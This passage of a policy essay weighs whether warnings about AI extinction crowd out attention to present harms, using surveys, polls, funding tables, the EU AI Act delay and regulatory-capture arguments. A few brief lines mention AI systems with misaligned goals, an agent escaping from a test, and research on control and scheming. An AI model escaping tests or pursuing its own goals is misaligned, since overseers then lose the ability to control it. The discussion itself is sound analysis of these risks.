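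The 3% also depends on how Karanam drew the categories. Losing control of AI could fall under existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent systems or disempowerment. These four categories add up to 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use, but the true share is probably lower because one answer could count in several categories.

Only about 4% of those invited responded, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Non-response bias could therefore be large, and its direction is hard to guess. Researchers preoccupied with extinction might be keen to say so, or might skip a survey about general attitudes because they expect little from it.

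### Why "greatest worry" and "probability" differ

The 3% from London is a share of people, while the 5% median from AI Impacts is the probability that a typical respondent gives to an event, so the two figures measure different things.

If 100 researchers all thought there was a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity and an 80% chance that it floods elections with convincing fakes, all 100 might name fakes as their greatest worry. The London survey would then show 0% worrying most about extinction, while the same people's median estimate in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 1% might name it as their greatest worry because it would be so much worse than anything else.

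Most people treat risks at home the same way. A homeowner may well say her greatest worry is the mortgage, but she still thinks the house could burn down, so she pays for insurance and keeps a smoke alarm.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask for probabilities because they think these hide how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are. That is a reasonable complaint about a single median, but their own question also leaves out information, since it doesn't record what respondents would have put second. They conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The survey supports working on those present concerns better than it supports neglecting future risks, because it can't show how many respondents would also want someone to study catastrophe.

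### Eleven scenarios side by side

In 2023 AI Impacts asked a question that let people be worried about several things at once. According to Grace and colleagues, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from the most respondents:

- AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes (86%).
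- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale (79%).
- AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%).
- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73%).
- AI worsens economic inequality (71%).

Bias that makes unjust situations worse came sixth, just ahead of a powerful AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe. Every scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of respondents. The percentages for false information and manipulation are so high that at least 65% of respondents must have been seriously concerned about both. The two kinds of risk are also mixed in the ranking. Engineered viruses, which could kill millions of people, rank above both inequality and bias.

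Respondents ranked second from last in concern the scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions. Yet in the same survey they gave their highest median probability, 10%, to a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI. These results are hard to reconcile, though perhaps a "reduced role" sounded mild. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't distinguish between these reasons.

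The survey also included a small experiment. It asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave examples of what that research covers. Half of them saw an extra example about bias in AI. If researchers thought bias competed with safety work or distracted from it, the extra example should have changed their support. It made no difference, and 70% of all respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

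People who think a problem is important may still not want to work on it first. The survey described Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

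Another survey suggests that the two worries can reinforce each other. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, found that 36% of respondents considered an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, rising to 46% among women and 53% among under-represented minorities. Michael and colleagues offer the possible explanation that these groups may be more pessimistic about managing future technology because AI has already harmed them disproportionately. The survey's response rate was low, but if concern about present harms simply displaced concern about catastrophe, we would expect the people closest to those harms to worry least about catastrophe.

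### A lower bar for catastrophe

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates from a panel of 272 experts who scored both kinds of risk on one scale. The panel included AI safety researchers, academics, government officials and risk managers at banks and other large companies. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates, see the rest of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. For 18 of 24 areas of risk, the panel's average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments add no new AI-specific precautions.

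These numbers look far more alarming than the 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition. For the institute, a catastrophe has to kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. For MIT's panel it was enough for AI to cause any one of the following:

- more than a million deaths
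- more than $100 billion in damage
- an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms

The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. If Carlsmith's trillion dollars is the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas, a single Katrina would count as a catastrophe for the MIT panel. The third threshold is a matter of judgement, since two experts could disagree about whether privacy had collapsed in the same country. The published figures are means, not medians.

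Combining the risks gives another reason for caution. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 85%. The risks clearly overlap, since a cyberattack could also be a case of dangerous capabilities, so the panel's estimates imply a lower total. That total is still high enough for people to check it within a few years.

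The mixture of risks matters more than the percentages in judging whether concern about extinction competes with concern about present harms. The panel's five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Even in a scenario where companies and governments take cost-effective precautions, the experts put five risks above 10%, including centralised power, the combination of inequality and unemployment, weapons, and dangerous capabilities. Experts asked about all the risks together evidently don't think that taking one group of dangers seriously requires them to dismiss the other.

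### Polls since September 2026

Public opinion is a rougher test than an experiment, but the warnings of September 2026 reached many more people than any experiment could. If talk of extinction makes people worry less about other things, concern about jobs should have fallen that autumn.

Talk of extinction seems to have had an effect. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

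Worry about jobs was already high before then:

- The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research figures that TechRadar reported.
- In March 2026, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).
- In February 2026, 63% expected fewer jobs, about the same as in September 2025, according to YouGov (2026).

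Later polls show no sign of a collapse in concern about present harms. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *The Terminator* told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. In October, 57% of Americans viewed AI negatively, and the risks they cited included hacking and job losses, according to KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026).

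People also continued to worry about human misuse of AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March.

This is only weak evidence against the distraction argument. The figures on jobs before and after September come from different questions, and even if worry about jobs held steady, it might have grown without the news about extinction. YouGov found that fear of extinction rose among liberals but not among conservatives, so a better test would be to check whether liberals' worry about jobs fell relative to conservatives'.

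One earlier poll partly fits the distraction argument. YouGov found in 2025 that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. But slightly more people were very concerned about particular effects of AI, which doesn't suggest that fear of extinction had displaced other fears in general. People may also have become less worried about their own industry for reasons unrelated to extinction.

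Voters can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Only about 2% of voters did both, so roughly two-thirds of those who named AI did not think extinction likely. Belief in extinction therefore had little effect on voters' priorities at that point, and it is hard to see how it could have led them to rank jobs or bias lower. The events of September may have changed this.

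### Searches and followers in 2023

Unlike polls, internet search data show what people look up without a pollster prompting them. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher posted a study of search trends on a forum for effective altruists. It covered the surge of interest in existential risk that followed the release of GPT-4 and the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March.

Google searches for 11 of 14 topics connected with present harms were higher after the surge than in the months before it. These topics included algorithmic bias, copyright, and critics such as Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker. Critics also seemed to gain Twitter followers faster than before.

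Interest in all aspects of AI was growing in 2023, so the researcher tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from the general boom. They used a statistical model in which searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias depend on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally and other unknown influences. For ten of the 14 topics, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk was not clearly different from zero. It was positive for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. It was negative for copyright and, very slightly, for "AI ethics".

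The model works only if the unknown influences on each topic are unrelated to one another, which is unlikely. A single news event, such as the launch of a new chatbot, could prompt people to search for both extinction and copyright. One warning sign of this problem is that interest in existential risk appeared to *reduce* searches for Paul Christiano, who works on that subject. The researcher, who leans towards the existential-risk side, calls the evidence weak.

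Searches for a critic are also a poor measure of attention to the harms she studies. Bender was one of the best-known opponents of extinction talk in 2023, and many people who looked her up may have wanted her opinion of the doomsday warnings. If so, the rise in searches for her is weak evidence that attention to biased software or badly paid workers had grown.

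## Effects on research money, law and corporate power

Even if public concern about present harms holds steady, as it largely did in the Zurich experiments, donors could still move their money elsewhere, legislators could drop other plans, and large companies could gain from the resulting rules. Displacement would do the most damage in these three areas, and it can be studied there because grants, laws and lobbying leave records.

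### Two sets of donors

Money for AI safety has grown very fast. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mostly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

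Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by a platform for funding such projects, compares 13 funders:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Eight others | $32m | $238m |
| Total | about $570m | about $1.85bn |

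The totals are rough. Funders sometimes give to one another, so the list counts some money twice, and two of the smaller funders have no figure for 2025. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because Manifund counts every grant from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by November it had not published a list of these grants. Even without that $250 million, the total would have more than doubled.

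Work on fairness, labour and accountability has no comparable list, but its largest recent pledge is much smaller than the sums committed to AI safety. In October 2025 ten US foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, launched Humanity AI with $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing the influence of AI's "moneyed developers". The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The first grants, announced in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*, were about a twentieth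 of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026. The ten foundations also make their own grants, so these figures understate their spending.

A gap this large doesn't show that one side took money from the other. None of the ten foundations is among the funders Manifund lists. If Moskovitz had never worried about AI, he might well have spent more on malaria or farm animals, which Coefficient Giving also supports, and no more on biased hiring software. A donor who funds both kinds of work would be a better test. The OpenAI Foundation comes close, because it also supports community groups. It gave them $50 million in 2025 and, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), another $50 million in 2026, while its safety budget grew from nothing. But those grants help local charities, arts groups and newsrooms explore uses of AI, not investigate its harms.

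Some researchers who study bias lost money because the US government cut their funding. In 2025 the Trump administration ended or froze more than 3,800 grants from two federal science agencies, with about $3 billion still unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. Most of that money had nothing to do with AI, but the cancelled projects included one on using AI tools to reduce bias in medical information, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. The administration was bringing research into line with its own priorities, so the computer scientist who ran that project probably did not lose the grant to AI safety research.

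Separate donors can still compete for the same people. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries to attract the best candidates. A graduate student who cares about both bias and loss of control may therefore choose the field with more money.

### What researchers publish

If safety were drawing many researchers away from ethics, the share of papers on ethics should fall. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. "Ethics" covered research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and "safety" covered research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems.

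| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |

Silva argues that safety research has come to overshadow ethics research, and it did overtake ethics in 2025. But ethics papers nearly quadrupled over the same period, and their share of all papers rose. At the seven general conferences on machine learning and language technology, the ethics share fell to 4.2% in 2025, but this was still above the share of around 3% that Silva's other figures imply for 2020. Ethics research might have grown even faster without the boom in safety, but the growth of safety research did not shrink it.

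Most of the safety papers also have little to do with extinction. About 72% are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Much of the rest would be useful to any company that wants its chatbot to behave as intended, so commercial demand may explain the boom just as well as fear of catastrophe.

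Silva has better evidence for a different complaint, that safety research ignores the people AI already harms. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions usually put social bias under ethics. But of the 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm as a safety problem. If governments and companies adopt the safety field's definition of danger, they could leave discrimination out of their plans even though ethics researchers are publishing more than ever.

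AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83% of co-authorship links stayed within one field. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Yet half of the authors with two or more papers had touched on both subjects, judging by the keywords in their work, so some researchers could plausibly move from one field to the other if funding shifted.

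### The postponement of Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both present harms and loss of control. Its rules for "high-risk" systems apply to AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing, where unfair treatment is a central worry. Other rules apply to general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control.

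The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The change took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, notes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so they stayed in force. The EU therefore delayed protection against discrimination but not protection against systemic risk, as the distraction argument would predict.

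The people who asked for the delay had other reasons. In July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 large European companies called for a two-year "clock-stop" on both sets of duties, arguing that unclear, overlapping rules could harm Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. If they had succeeded, the rules on systemic risk would have been suspended too. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, refused at first but proposed delaying the high-risk duties that November. It acted partly under pressure from the United States, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement*. President Trump had threatened tariffs over European technology rules. Technology companies were also lobbying in Brussels, and Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* cites an estimate by two campaign groups that they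 spent more than €151 million on it in 2025.

Supporters of the delay also had a practical argument. The easiest way for a company to show that it meets the high-risk rules is to follow official technical standards, but these were late. Several countries had also not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the law. *AI omnibus* (DigitalEurope, 2026), a paper from an industry association, argues that companies could not realistically comply under these conditions. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the small business association also wanted the rules to wait until standards and guidance were available.

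Charities, trade unions and consumer groups opposed the changes. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, but it estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The final law contains those dates, which the Commission had already proposed as the latest possible deadlines.

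None of these reasons has anything to do with existential risk. In 2026 the heads of seven large European technology companies, including Airbus and Siemens, published another letter asking for simpler rules. heise's *Wake-up call from industry* describes it as a warning of an "existential crisis", meaning Europe's loss of competitiveness. Worry about AI takeover might still have contributed to the delay indirectly, for example if officials spent so long on the rules for general-purpose models that they neglected the high-risk standards. That claim would need evidence of how officials divided their time. The missing standards and the lobbying are enough to explain the delay.

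The same amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban was to apply from December 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Legislators could therefore act quickly on a present harm when it was obvious and few companies wanted to defend it. A rejected job applicant is harder to protect because she may never learn that software turned her down.

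### The United States in 2026

The US federal government has relied more on companies' cooperation than on law. In September 2026 the White House signed an accord in which leading AI companies made voluntary commitments. Such an accord takes up little of Congress's time, so it is unlikely to have pushed aside a bill on hiring software or nurses' pay. It could do so indirectly if politicians treated it as a reason not to legislate at all.

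In the campaign for that November's midterm elections, the risk of catastrophe competed for attention with jobs, electricity prices and children's safety. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that by mid-October donors worried about AI safety had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties who favour regulation. On the other side, Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million in mid-year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to it, partly because the company's staff revolted.

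Fear of catastrophe and opposition to data centres seem to have helped each other politically. Curi writes that viral warnings of catastrophe and local opposition to data centres, in both Democratic and Republican districts, made it harder for candidates to accept money from the AI industry. Voters angry about their electricity bills and voters afraid of extinction could therefore support the same candidate. Several safety donors told Curi that they mainly wanted to stop industry money from silencing politicians. That would also help politicians who wanted to talk about jobs.

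Shared support for a candidate doesn't guarantee a balanced law. A politician who wins with money from safety donors may put those donors' concerns first and leave biased software for later. The next Congress will be a better test of the distraction argument than the campaign was, because its committees will have to choose which bills to take up.

### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by the companies they are meant to restrain, to those companies' advantage. Some critics think that talk of extinction leads to it in four steps:

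1. Leading AI companies stress extreme risks.
2. Governments respond by requiring licences, tests or audits from anyone who builds advanced AI.
3. Only large companies can afford to comply.
4. Smaller rivals drop out and the market becomes more concentrated, which is itself a present harm.

The first step has clearly happened. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could produce systems beyond human control. Senior leaders signed as well as junior staff, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

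*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask for the rules that the second step predicts or mention licences, and it calls for the ability to slow down without saying when anyone should use it. The effect of any rules on competition would depend on their details. A limit on only the most advanced systems would restrict the leading developers first and give others a chance to catch up, whereas requiring a permit for every large training run could keep newcomers out. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

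The companies' lobbying fits the second step badly. If OpenAI wanted costly rules to burden its rivals, it should welcome the compulsory outside audits that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused it of opposing. In Europe, many large companies asked for lighter obligations and later deadlines in 2025 and 2026. A defender of the argument could answer that companies talk about distant dangers so that they can write the rules themselves, and oppose any rules that would bind them now. That is possible, but it predicts weak rules for everyone, whereas the four-step argument predicts strict rules that only large companies can afford.

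Weak rules can also be a form of capture, since a company that defeats an audit law has shaped the rules to its own advantage. Companies can do this without mentioning extinction. In Brussels, they got most of the delay they wanted by citing competitiveness and the lack of standards, though the delay may have been partly justified, since small firms wanted it too.

Simple arithmetic supports the third step. If every AI developer had to pay $2 million for an audit, the fee would be 0.004% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion and 20% for one with $10 million. But governments can exempt small firms or require less of them. The EU's AI Act already gives small businesses simpler paperwork and takes their size into account when setting fines, and the European Commission proposed extending this treatment to somewhat larger firms.

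A survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, gives some evidence on the fourth step. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% of respondents expect only a few countries or companies to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expect dozens to. They suggest that respondents disagree because they have different expectations about the technology. If better AI keeps requiring more computing power, few can afford to build it, with or without licences.

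Many respondents did expect some responses to extreme risk to concentrate the industry further. More than 60% expected this from a government takeover of a leading AI company or a serious AI accident, and 43% expected it from a binding international treaty. But more than 70% thought a treaty or an accident would make the rules more coherent. Many respondents therefore see a trade-off between effective control of AI and wide access to it, which is the best-supported part of the capture argument.

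Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* lists regulatory capture among the respondents' top concerns, along with job disruption and the erosion of democracy. Only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. The survey shows that worry about capture is common among people who study power for a living, but not that talk of extinction causes capture. Companies could also gain power over governments through their wealth, their expertise or their importance to the economy. The sample is also narrow, since CFR recruited respondents mainly from its own members and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. Only 237 of the 362 respondents completed every section.

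Calling for restraint can also cost AI companies money. Martin notes that their shares fell after their leaders endorsed a slowdown, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the company's sale of shares. This is only weak evidence against the view that the warnings are mere advertising, because investors can recover from a bad week, and new rules might protect the companies' profits for years.

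A less obvious danger is that AI safety groups depend on the industry's wealth. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. If such groups come to rely on AI fortunes, their budgets will rise and fall with the share prices of the companies they check. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), people in the field discuss how likely the companies' valuations are to fall by 80% within two years, and one guesses above 10%.

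Some funders try to stay independent of AI companies. Coefficient Giving and the fund behind it normally donate their shares in AI companies to a malaria charity. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Without such precautions, safety groups might hesitate to support a measure that would hurt their donors, such as breaking up a large AI company.

### Where the two agendas compete and where they share tools

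The sharpest conflict is over openly released models, which anyone can download and modify. They help small companies, such as those building language tools for Ethiopia, compete without paying a large developer, and they let independent researchers look for bias. But a developer can't take a model back once it is released, which is alarming if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In the CFR survey, more than 65% of respondents said that a major open release would spread advanced capabilities more widely. Wider access eases worries about concentrated power but adds to worries about misuse. Restricting only the few models that fail tests for dangerous abilities would reduce the conflict, though it would still protect the largest companies from having to compete with those models.

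Licensing creates a similar problem. If a government requires a licence only for the most expensive training runs, most small firms will never need one, but a newcomer that wants to challenge the leaders will. Regulators could reduce this effect by paying for the tests or by attaching conditions to licences about fair treatment of rivals. They can't remove it, since licensing is useful only if the government sometimes refuses a licence.

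Audits are easier to share, because inspectors looking for bias and for dangerous behaviour need many of the same disclosures, though they run different tests. Silva points out that most leading companies' safety policies focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no threshold at which discrimination would force the company to act. If an audit law copied those policies, inspectors might never look at hiring decisions. But one policy can cover both kinds of harm. Nvidia's also includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee.

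A single public register of incidents could also cover both loss of control and present harms, such as an agent that escapes from a test and a hospital program that underestimates how ill some patients are. According to Axios, governments do not yet require companies to report serious incidents publicly, but OpenAI says it is working on a formal policy for doing so. If a law counts only deaths or large financial losses as serious, it will miss most discrimination, which usually consists of many small injustices.

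Liability, the duty to pay for the harm one causes, may do more to prevent present harms than catastrophic ones. A rejected job applicant or an underpaid nurse can sue a company, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to fix its product. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. Courts can still discourage the carelessness that leads to smaller accidents, and legislators could require developers to carry insurance so that they pay something for dangerous work before anything goes wrong. Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists liability laws among his priorities for restricting AI. He and someone who represents rejected job applicants could support the same bill, though perhaps for different reasons.
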